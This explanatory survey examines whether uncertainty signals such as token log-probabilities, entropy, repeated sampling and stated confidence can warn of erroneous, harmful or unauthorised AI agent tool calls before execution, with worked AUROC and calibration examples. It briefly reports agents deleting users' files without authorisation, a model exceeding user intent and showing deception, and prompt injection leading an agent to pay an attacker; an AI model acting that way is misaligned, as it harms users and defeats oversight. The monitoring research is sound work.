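# Does model uncertainty predict risky agent actions, and does the signal fade with scale?

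## What counts as uncertainty, risk and a useful warning

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a file system or a payment service, and reading what they return. Some of these calls contain mistakes, some cause damage, and some exceed what the user allowed. Because software carries out the calls, a bad one can do more harm than a wrong sentence in a chat. Language models also produce numbers that reflect how uncertain their output is. Researchers have used these numbers for years to predict which answers to a question are wrong, but have only more recently applied them to agents. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on model uncertainty still concerns single questions and answers, although agents already make bookings and modify databases.

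Whether uncertainty can warn of a bad tool call depends on what counts as a bad call, which number is used to measure uncertainty, and how the warning is scored. A signal may predict mistakes but not harm. It may also work in the fairly small models that researchers have tested and fail in the larger ones that companies deploy.

### A payment, step by step

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in simulated workplaces, including a bank with 11 tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent first calls a tool that opens the file, and the software returns the text of the bill. The agent then calls the payment tool with a recipient and an amount. Each tool call is a structured request, such as a function name with arguments, for other software to execute. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, calls and results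 on one task.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides the exchange into five steps: the application sends a request with a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, the application executes code using the call's arguments, the application sends the result back, and the model answers or makes further calls. A warning about the payment has to arrive after the model returns the call, so that there is a call to judge, and before the application executes it and the money moves.

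The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, already recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that applications show the user a call's inputs before sending them. But a user who must read every call gains little from having an agent, hence the interest in a number that picks out the few calls worth reading. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, want such a number before execution for calls that are hard to reverse, such as money transfers and deletions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that a confidence score attached to the last step of a trajectory comes too late to help with a mistake made near the start.

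### Mistaken, harmful and unauthorised calls

A "risky action" can be erroneous, harmful or unauthorised, and these don't always occur together. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill. If the bill is for 98.70 and the agent enters 89.70, the call is erroneous because it fails the task, though it does little damage. If the bill is a forgery and the agent pays it exactly as the user asked, the call is harmful even though it follows the instruction. If the current account is short of money and the agent moves some over from savings without asking, that transfer is unauthorised, even though the payment goes through and nobody loses anything.

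Real incidents usually fit more than one category. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, running with full access to users' machines, had deleted files in a handful of cases. The model tried to overwrite a variable pointing to a temporary directory and wiped the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake, which puts it among the errors, and it was plainly harmful as well. The OECD's incident entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), emphasises that users had not authorised the deletions. An incident can be mistaken, harmful and unauthorised at once, but these descriptions suggest different detectors. A signal that tracks the model's uncertainty about a variable name might catch the slip. It is much less clear that it would catch a call that follows the model's reasoning exactly but does something the user never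 asked for.

That last kind of behaviour is a current concern. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model tended to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates remained low. In September 2026 the company decided not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the reasons included high levels of deception and that the model went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

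Experiments need a label for every call, and the labels are narrower than these everyday categories. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, ran agents on AgentDojo tasks and compared each step with a reference solution. A step counts as correct only if the number and order of calls, the choice of tool and the arguments all meet the benchmark's requirements. Some of their tests include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that an agent reads. An agent that follows a planted instruction and sends money to the attacker therefore gets the same label as one that gets a date wrong. A missing call also counts as an error, even though signals based on a call's text can't be computed when there is no call.

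Ye and colleagues, by contrast, left out calls too malformed for the software to interpret, reasoning that a call that never runs cannot do irreversible damage. These were only 3.4% of outputs on their combined tasks, and including them barely changed the ranking of methods. Still, the two studies define error slightly differently, and neither measures harm. AgentDojo itself can separate error from harm, since it has one check for whether the user's task succeeded and another for whether the attacker got what they wanted. Bhandari and Lingthep stress that detecting an attack is also different from predicting a bad call, because an agent may read a planted instruction and carry on with its task.

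### Four ways to read uncertainty

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it produced. It is close to zero for a likely token (about −0.1 at a probability of 0.9) and more negative for an unlikely one (about −2.3 at 0.1). Researchers often flip the sign so a higher number means more risk.

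Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, regardless of which one it produces. It is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probabilities become more even. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) instead computes entropy over 17 possible actions (16 tool calls and a plain reply), because token entropy is high in free-form reasoning and very low in fixed formatting and in arguments copied from the context. In the bank example, the model is nearly certain of the brackets around the arguments whatever happens, and probably also of an account number copied from the bill, even if the bill is forged. Uncertainty about whether to pay at all is more likely to appear where the model chooses the tool.

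Self-consistency is the share of repeated samples that agree. Bhandari and Lingthep generated four outputs per step, one with no randomness and three with some, and compared the function names and arguments. If three outputs pay the same amount to the same account and the fourth opens a file, the agreement is 0.75 and the uncertainty is 0.25. With four samples, the score can take only a few values, so many calls will have the same score.

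A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the samples that mean the same thing and then computes entropy over the groups. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are the same answer in different words. They also note that equivalence is harder to settle for actions, where it depends on consequences. Two payments of 50, for example, may or may not be the same action as one payment of 100.

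Verbalized confidence is the simplest of these measures to obtain, because one only has to ask the model how likely its call is to be right. The answer depends on how the question is phrased, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. It also reflects both whether the model has usable information about its own uncertainty and whether its words convey that information accurately. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating stated confidence and token probabilities as interchangeable, because either can be reliable while the other is not.

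Oh and colleagues note that token probabilities require no extra computation, but many providers do not consistently give access to them. Repeated sampling works without that access but takes a great deal of computation over a long task. Asking the model how confident it is takes little computation, though the method has little theory behind it.

### Calibration is not discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the calls given 70% confidence turn out to be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the calls into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct calls, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90%, and 45 of these (75%) are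 right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 22 of these (55%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say researchers rarely justify.

Discrimination is a signal's ability to rank bad calls above good ones, regardless of its absolute values. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. For a risk score, AUROC is how often a randomly drawn bad call scores higher than a randomly drawn good one. In both cases, 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

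For example, an agent makes five calls. The two wrong ones have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong call with each right call gives six pairs. The wrong call has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

An agent that states 80% confidence for every call and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because every pair of a wrong and a right call is a tie, and a tie counts as half a win. Its stated confidence therefore doesn't help in choosing which call to stop. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 60%.

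Risk scores can also rank calls well but be poorly calibrated. Halving all five scores in the small case keeps their order the same, so AUROC is still 0.83. But read as probabilities, the halved scores imply that about 24% of the calls are wrong, when 40% are. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found real models whose confidence separated right from wrong answers well but had high calibration error.

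Researchers disagree about whether to prioritise calibration or discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures discrimination, less interpretable and less useful for deployment. Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination first, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale. Discrimination seems more important for warnings about tool calls. An operator with records of past calls can correct a bad scale, but if the model reports 80% confidence for every call, rescaling won't show which calls are wrong. Calibration matters when someone has to weigh the risk of error against the stakes, for example by accepting a 5% chance of error on a payment of 20 but not on one of 20,000.

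A useful warning needs a well-chosen threshold as well as a good AUROC. In the small case, stopping every call that scores above 0.5 catches one wrong call, misses the other and interrupts one right call. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both and still interrupts only that one right call. AUROC also ignores the base rate, which is the share of all calls that are bad. When bad calls are rare, most alarms may be false even if the ranking is good.

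Yona and colleagues reviewed studies of factual question answering and found that AUROC mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. To show what such values mean in practice, they simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. At an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. These figures are for questions rather than tool calls, but the same tradeoff applies to a monitor that blocks payments, since catching more bad payments means blocking more good ones.

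### What "scale" can mean

The scale at which a warning is said to fade could be measured in several ways, most commonly by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Bhandari and Lingthep compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the eight models that Ye and colleagues tested range from 0.5 to 12 billion. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from models encoding more facts, and much less from models getting better at separating questions they can answer correctly from those they cannot. If that carries over to tool calls, a larger model would make fewer mistakes, but its uncertainty would be no better at predicting the ones that remain.

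Training compute is the amount of arithmetic done during training. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of training data, so two models of the same size can have very different training compute. The kind of training also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that later training to follow instructions and please human raters worsens calibration even while accuracy improves. A difference between an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one may therefore come from a change in training method rather than from size.

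Reasoning length can change from one task to the next even when the model stays the same. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which longer reasoning increased the rate of false statements, and others in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better. A model may also settle the recipient and the amount during a long stretch of reasoning before the call begins, so the call's own tokens may show little uncertainty. *AlphaDiana* (2026) ran one model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, on the same benchmark under several harnesses (the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools), so the number of parameters and the training compute did not change. When the model answered directly, and also under a harness called OpenCode, wrong trajectories formed a long tail with low entropy. Under another harness, ZeroClaw, wrong trajectories had higher entropy than correct ones.

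There is less evidence about the largest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. When a provider withholds token probabilities, outside researchers have to extrapolate from smaller, open models to estimate how log-probability or entropy behaves in that provider's models.

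## Token probabilities and repeated samples as warnings about a tool call

A tool call is a string of tokens, each with its own log-probability, but anyone deciding whether to run the call needs one number for the whole string. Researchers get that number either by combining the token probabilities of a single call or by having the model write the call several times and measuring how much the versions differ.

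### From token probabilities to one score

Let a call have L tokens, and let pᵢ be the probability the model assigned to the i-th token, given everything before it. The negative log-likelihood of that token is −log pᵢ, where log is the natural logarithm.

Take a payment call in which the function name has probability 0.99, the account number 0.6 and the amount 0.95, and twenty punctuation tokens have 0.999 each. (Real account numbers usually take several tokens, but one keeps the arithmetic short.) The three common ways to combine these values give very different results:

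| Score | Formula | Value for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −Σ log pᵢ | 0.59 |
| Mean | −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ | 0.026 |
| Maximum | max (−log pᵢ) | 0.51 |

The account number contributes 0.51 of the 0.59 total. The amount adds 0.05, the function name 0.01, and the punctuation 0.02. Dividing the total by the call's 23 tokens gives a score of 0.026, about what the call would get if every token had a probability of 0.97.

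By comparison, a call of only three tokens, each with probability 0.97, has a sum of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.03. Both scores sensibly rank the payment as much riskier. But the short call's mean is also 0.03, slightly above the payment's 0.026, so averaging ranks the payment as safer. This happens because the payment's twenty near-certain punctuation marks offset its one doubtful argument in the mean. With another eighty such tokens, the payment's mean would fall below 0.007, although the payee would be just as uncertain.

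The sum is also flawed, because it grows with the length of the call. A call of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.997, has a sum of 0.60, about the same as the payment, even though none of its tokens is doubtful.

Raising e to the power of the sum, −0.59, gives the product of all the token probabilities, 0.55, which can be used as a confidence. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) used this product as the raw confidence of tool calls by three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They left out formatting tokens because these made the estimate noisier. Using the lowest token probability instead of the product made little difference, as one would expect if most calls, like the payment, get nearly all their uncertainty from one token. The product was a poor estimate of the probability that a call was right, with a smoothed calibration error between 0.18 and 0.31.

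All these scores use only the probability of the token that the model produced. Entropy uses the whole distribution at a position:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v that could come next.

The account number has a negative log-likelihood of 0.51 no matter how the remaining probability of 0.4 is distributed, but the entropy is 0.67 if one other account gets all of it and 1.23 if four others get 0.1 each. Researchers often have probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each position. *AlphaDiana* rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, so its entropy measures the spread among the recorded tokens only. If only the top two were recorded in the second case, the entropy would be 0.41 instead of 1.23.

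### Sampling the same call several times

Semantic entropy, introduced in the previous section for short answers, needs some adaptation for tool calls. Ye and colleagues first had each model write ten calls for the same request, sampling each token in proportion to its probability. Nobody has to execute these calls, so sampling a payment call ten times doesn't transfer any money.

A parser then turns each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured record of which function the call uses and which value each named argument has. The tree ignores spacing, the style of quotation marks and the order of the arguments. Calls with the same tree go into the same group. Each group gets a probability, which is either its share of the ten samples or the combined probability of the calls in it, rescaled so that all groups add up to 1. Semantic entropy is the entropy over these groups:

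H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over every group c.

Suppose six of the ten samples pay 98.70 to account A, three pay it to account B, and one pays a different amount to A. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90. It would be zero if all ten agreed and log 10, or about 2.30, if no two did. If two of the six matching payments listed the amount before the account, a method that compares exact strings would split the six into groups of four and two. The entropy would rise to 1.28, even though the model's uncertainty about the amount and the account had not changed.

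The original version of semantic entropy was designed for ordinary prose and uses a separate language model to judge whether two answers imply each other. Ye and colleagues tested this on one model and got an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for exact string matching. The judging model may miss the difference between two calls that are worded almost identically but send money to different people.

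### What the Berkeley function-calling tests found

Ye and colleagues compared these scores on eight fairly small open models, using requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a collection of mostly Python tasks. In 400 requests, the model has one function available and must call it once. In another 200 it must choose from several functions, in 200 it must make several calls, and in 200 it must do both. A response is correct if its syntax tree matches the reference answer.

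The researchers also added requests that none of the available functions could satisfy, where the right response is to make no call. They kept only the cases in which the model made a call anyway, because a refusal contains no call to score. All of these cases are errors, and they test whether a score can flag a call when the model should not have made one.

The AUROC values below are averages over the eight models. They exclude the few calls that the software could not parse, more than half of which came from one model. The first column gives the range across the four kinds of answerable request.

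| Score | Separate tasks | All answerable tasks combined | With unanswerable requests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.71–0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mean | 0.72–0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Maximum | 0.66–0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, exact strings | 0.66–0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy, syntax trees | 0.69–0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Number of tokens | 0.49–0.58 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The simplest score, the sum, therefore did best on the combined tasks, and it needs only the call the model was already going to produce. But its lead over semantic entropy is small. In paired tests across the eight models, the difference between the sum and the syntax-tree version of semantic entropy was statistically significant only on the two sets that included unanswerable requests. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 improved semantic entropy's performance by 0.04 on the combined answerable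 tasks, enough to overtake the sum. Generating ten extra samples doesn't seem to improve predictions reliably, but it doesn't clearly harm them either.

An AUROC of this size has some practical value. On requests that require both choosing functions and making several calls, declining to run the most uncertain 30% raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. That result used a variant of the sum that counts only tokens involving a real choice, such as function names and argument values. The variant's average AUROC on the combined tasks was 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the full sum, but the gain was not consistent across models. Calibration error improved more clearly, falling from 0.147 to 0.091.

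The combined column deserves more weight than the separate tasks, because an operator would usually set one threshold for every kind of call. AUROC compares pairs of calls, one wrong and one right, so combining two tasks adds pairs in which the wrong call comes from one task and the right call from the other. The combined AUROC is therefore not simply a weighted average of the separate scores, as combined accuracy would be.

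A small example shows how mixing tasks with short and long calls can lower AUROC. In the task with short calls, two wrong calls score 0.4 and 0.5, and two right ones score 0.1 and 0.2. In the task with long calls, the wrong ones score 1.4 and 1.5, and the right ones score 0.9 and 1.0. AUROC is 1.0 within each task. When the tasks are combined, both short wrong calls score below both long right calls, so four of the sixteen pairs of a wrong and a right call are misordered, and AUROC drops to 0.75.

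Mixing tasks can also raise AUROC if the harder task tends to get higher scores. The number of tokens is nearly useless as a warning within most of the separate tasks, but its AUROC is 0.61 when they are combined. Requests that need several calls have longer answers, and the models get them wrong more often. Taking the mean divides out this information about length, which probably explains why the mean falls to 0.71 on the combined tasks while the sum stays at 0.76.

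Sampling is among the better methods for ordinary questions, but it adds little for tool calls because the samples vary less. Ye and colleagues found that the average token in a tool call had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 in answers to questions from a standard factual benchmark. Ten samples formed 3.4 groups on average, compared with 6.4 for the factual questions. Tool calls are more predictable because the function descriptions are in the context and the format leaves few valid ways to continue.

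In one case, part of the request was for the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. The model added "year=1882" to the function call, although the function has no "year" argument. The token probabilities showed slight doubt at "year", but too little to produce an alternative in ten samples. All ten contained the same mistake, so they formed one group and the semantic entropy was zero. The sum still registered the doubt because it uses the probability of "year" directly, whether or not another word appears in the samples.

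### When the call is a program

Coding agents often write a whole program and then run it, so the tool call is much longer than one that makes a payment, and its correctness depends on how all the parts work together. Uncertainty signals predict errors less well for these calls, at least in small models. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 signals computed from generated programs and six computed from the prompt alone, using four open coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each program was run against a set of tests to check whether it worked.

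No signal ranked failures reliably across models and benchmarks. For each pairing of a model with one of two benchmarks of short functions, the best of the 17 signals had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, but the best signal varied between pairings. An operator couldn't have known in advance which one to use, so even these values overstate how well the method would work in practice. One example shows how a model can seem confident in a program that fails. The task requires comparing every pair of elements in a list, but the program compares only neighbours. Each line is ordinary code that the model can reasonably be expected to assign a high probability, and the program's average token probability is close to that of a correct solution.

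On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 tasks that make heavy use of software libraries, two of the four models gave their failing programs a higher average token probability than their working ones. The averages were 0.956 for failing programs and 0.943 for working ones with CodeLlama, and 0.920 and 0.897 with Qwen2.5-Coder. None of the most confident 10% of programs from either model passed their tests, although 6.5% of all CodeLlama's programs and 8.2% of all Qwen2.5-Coder's did.

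The same score worked much better for CodeLlama on a benchmark of introductory problems, where accepting only the most confident 10% of its programs raised the success rate from 46% to 66%. For another model, OpenCoder, the rate stayed at 71%. A threshold that works for one model and workload may therefore be useless or harmful for another.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also fitted a curve that converted CodeLlama's average confidence on the introductory problems into a probability of success. This reduced the mean squared error of the predictions from 0.459 to 0.248, but predicting the overall success rate of 46% for every program also gives an error of 0.248. The fitted probabilities were about right on average but gave almost no information about which programs would fail.

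Comparing samples by what the programs do gives better results. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models write ten additional programs for each problem. A language model then judged which programs would return the same outputs for all valid inputs, and the researchers computed entropy over the resulting groups. On 1,055 Python problems, this functional entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for scores based on token probabilities. The usual method, judging whether texts imply each other, failed again because it put most programs in a single group even when they did different things.

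Rathnasuriya and Yang did not test grouping by function, so their negative result does not rule it out. The two studies used different models and problems, which may explain part of the difference in their results. Functional entropy also relies on a capable second model that can read code, so it draws on more than the first model's own uncertainty. In both studies, however, token probabilities did not reliably predict whether a program would work.

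### Agents that take different paths

Researchers can also sample an agent's whole run repeatedly, rather than a single call. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four agents 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and could search for a document, open it or submit an answer. Each agent attempted every question ten times.

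Given identical inputs, the agents took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. An agent that took at most two different sequences on a question was right 82–87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41–65% when it took four or more. Mehta used disagreement to predict whether the most common final answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. These values come from the measure that worked best for each model, either the number of different sequences or the entropy of the final answers, so a measure chosen in advance might do somewhat worse.

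Part of the link between varied paths and errors comes from difficulty, because hard questions lead to both more searching and more mistakes. Disagreement may then indicate little more than a hard question. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average success of all four models. After adjusting for difficulty, the link remained strong for Gemini (a correlation of −0.49 between the number of paths and accuracy), was weak for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each), and disappeared for Claude. This matters less for monitoring than for explaining the errors, since it is still useful to be warned that a task is hard. But an estimate of difficulty that takes less computation might provide much of the same warning.

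Disagreement between repeated samples can't reveal an error that an agent makes every time. On 5.5–10% of the questions, the agents took at most two paths and settled on a wrong answer. Such cases made up 61% of errors by Claude, the most accurate of the four agents, but only 25% of errors by Llama, one of the least accurate. The two models differ in much more than size, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference explains the gap.

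Consistent errors also limit how much voting helps. Taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed helped more for every agent except Gemini's, raising accuracy by 6 to 14 points, to 87–88%, but these three agents left 38–46% of the questions unanswered.

Repeating whole runs is an awkward way to get a warning about a particular call. Agreement between runs at the second step alone predicted the final outcome at close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.60, so most of the useful information came from later steps. Mehta's tools only read from a fixed collection of documents, so one run could not affect the next. Running a payment task ten times would make ten payments, unless the operator first built a simulated bank.

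Comparing whole paths has another problem, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix in *GraphACM*. A harmless extra step in one run stops its sequence from matching the others, even if every later decision is the same. They ran agents ten times per task in a simulated household, a set of everyday apps and an online shop, using GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. Counting distinct sequences, as Mehta did, predicted task success with an average AUROC of 0.63, but only 0.48 to 0.53 on the apps. Entropy over groups of identical sequences did no better. This does not contradict the results of Ye and colleagues, because they compared single responses, which have no later actions for an extra step to misalign.

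Ma and colleagues instead compare the actions that the agent took in the same situation across runs, even if the runs reached it at different steps. For each situation, they calculate the share of pairs of runs that chose the same action. In one household task, five of ten runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 agree, so the score is 0.44. All ten runs later reached a second countertop and took the same actions from there, so each of those steps scored 1. A weighted average of the scores across all situations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81.

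The method worked least well in the online shop, at 0.64 to 0.72. Shopping follows a fixed routine of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying, and an agent can repeat that routine while buying the wrong thing. The bank payment has much the same structure, which suggests that agreement between runs may be a weaker signal for routine transactions than for open-ended tasks.

### Uncertainty over the next action

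Before an agent settles on any arguments, it has to choose a tool. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* measures uncertainty about that choice directly, in simulated customer service for a shop. The method takes the probability that the model will begin a tool call and divides it among the 16 tools according to the probabilities of their names. The remaining probability goes to replying to the customer. If πⱼ is the probability of action j, the entropy is

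H(π) = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, summed over all 17 actions,

with a maximum of log 17, or about 2.83. No sampling is necessary, but the calculation does require access to the model's probabilities.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, not which action is most likely. It is 0.056 whether an agent gives 0.99 to making a payment and 0.01 to asking the user, or the reverse, though at most one of these choices is likely to be right. The probabilities also depend on what the agent has just read, so a false document can make the wrong action look obvious.

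The study tested this by replacing one tool's response in 53 tasks and using Qwen3-8B to calculate the next action's probabilities. With the true response, the median entropy was about 0.005, so the model was nearly certain in most tasks and entropy could hardly fall further.

In one version, the order lookup returned an error message. Among the 22 tasks with a measurable spread beforehand, entropy dropped to almost zero in 15. The most likely action also changed in 15. Many of these changes were sensible, and over the rest of the trajectory the most common new choice was to look up the order again. The agent became more certain because the failed lookup made the next step obvious.

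In another version, the lookup returned a false but valid order status. Entropy fell to almost zero in 8 of 20 tasks and rose sharply in a few others. Over the rest of the trajectory, the most likely action changed 15 times, never to a tool that would have checked the order and nine times to a tool that modifies data. Low entropy after a strange response can therefore accompany either a reasonable retry or a confident mistake, and an operator has to look at the chosen action to tell which.

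A third version replaced the customer's payment method with somebody else's. The most likely action never changed, and entropy hardly moved. This is unsurprising, because the measure covers the choice of tool but not the arguments, which is where a wrong payment method would cause harm. It would also miss the uncertainty in the payment example at the start of this section, where the function name has a probability of 0.99, so entropy over actions is very low, but the account number has a probability of only 0.6. The experiment used a single 8-billion-parameter model in one setting. It replayed a fixed series of actions, so it shows immediate reactions, not how often tasks would have failed.

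Changes in entropy after a call are sometimes more informative. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) examined two 8-billion-parameter models and used a language model to grade their tool calls. Entropy in the models' reasoning consistently fell after good calls and often rose after poor ones. A rise could prompt an agent to retry a poor search, but it would come too late to stop a payment.

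## What agents say about their own chances of success

Because stated confidence requires neither token probabilities nor repeated runs, researchers can collect it even from commercial agents working on long tasks.

### Asking before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected estimates of coding agents' chances of success at three stages. Before the work began, a reviewing agent read the task and the existing code but could not change or run anything. During the work, a reviewer read what the coding agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, a reviewer read the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and could look through the changed program. The reviewer always ran on the same model as the coding agent, so differences between the estimates should not come from the models' capability.

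An early estimate can help a user decide whether to delegate a task, and a late one can help them decide whether a human should check the result. In the bill payment described earlier, an early estimate can't reflect anything suspicious in the bill because the agent hasn't opened it yet.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate their confidence at every step. The agent writes its reasoning and next action, then gives a confidence between 0 and 1 and explains it, including any concerns, missing information and alternatives it considered.

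Asking an agent about one step is different from asking about the whole task. Suppose an agent is correctly 95% sure of each of ten steps. If every step must succeed and errors are independent, it completes the task only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). These assumptions may not hold in real tasks, where an agent can repeat a failed search or make an early mistake that ruins everything after it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore ask agents directly about the outcome of the whole task. They contrast knowing the capital of France, which requires one fact, with fixing a bug, which requires a series of edits, commands and tests.

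### Predictions about 100 software tasks

The tasks of Kaddour and colleagues came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines across about four files. They tested three frontier models of the time, and all three predicted far more success than they achieved:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
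| Average prediction after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after the work, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error, before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Calibration error, after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error, after the work, looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

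Agents were more prone to overconfidence than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of the predictions for successful tasks gave less than 30%. Gemini's predictions before starting a task averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task below another.

The AUROC values are low and, with only 100 tasks, very imprecise. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. All four intervals include 0.5, so the predictions may have ranked tasks no better than chance.

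For all three models, predictions made before work began ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterward, even though the later reviewers had more information. The differences are not statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may distract a reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, the early reviewer gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a browser setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. The later reviewer gave an 82% chance after reading a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed.

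Confidence usually fell during the work. Between the first and last checks, Claude's average prediction dropped from 58% to 17%, and GPT's from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and the two groups' averages stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failures. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many that were going to succeed. Gemini was a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it solved only 22 tasks, too few to say much about the change.

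Claude's last check also shows that relatively low calibration error can accompany poor ranking. Claude predicted 17% success against a true rate of 27%, and its calibration error of 0.21 was the lowest in the table. But its AUROC was 0.52, so its estimates were barely better than chance at ranking successes above failures.

### Lower confidence or better judgement?

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating a patch's chance of success. Calibration improved for every model. For example, one patch that failed had added a field to the list of data that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer found it consistent with similar fields and gave the patch an 85% chance. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

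A reviewer that gave every patch a lower chance of success would also look better calibrated, because most of the patches were wrong. Suppose two correct patches have predictions of 90% and 80%, and two wrong ones have 85% and 70%. The average prediction is 81%, the true success rate is 50%, and AUROC is 0.75, because one of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong patch is in the wrong order. Subtracting 30 points from every prediction lowers the average to 51% but leaves AUROC at 0.75. Subtracting 30 points from only the wrong patches' predictions instead raises AUROC to 1.0, although the average is still too high at 66%.

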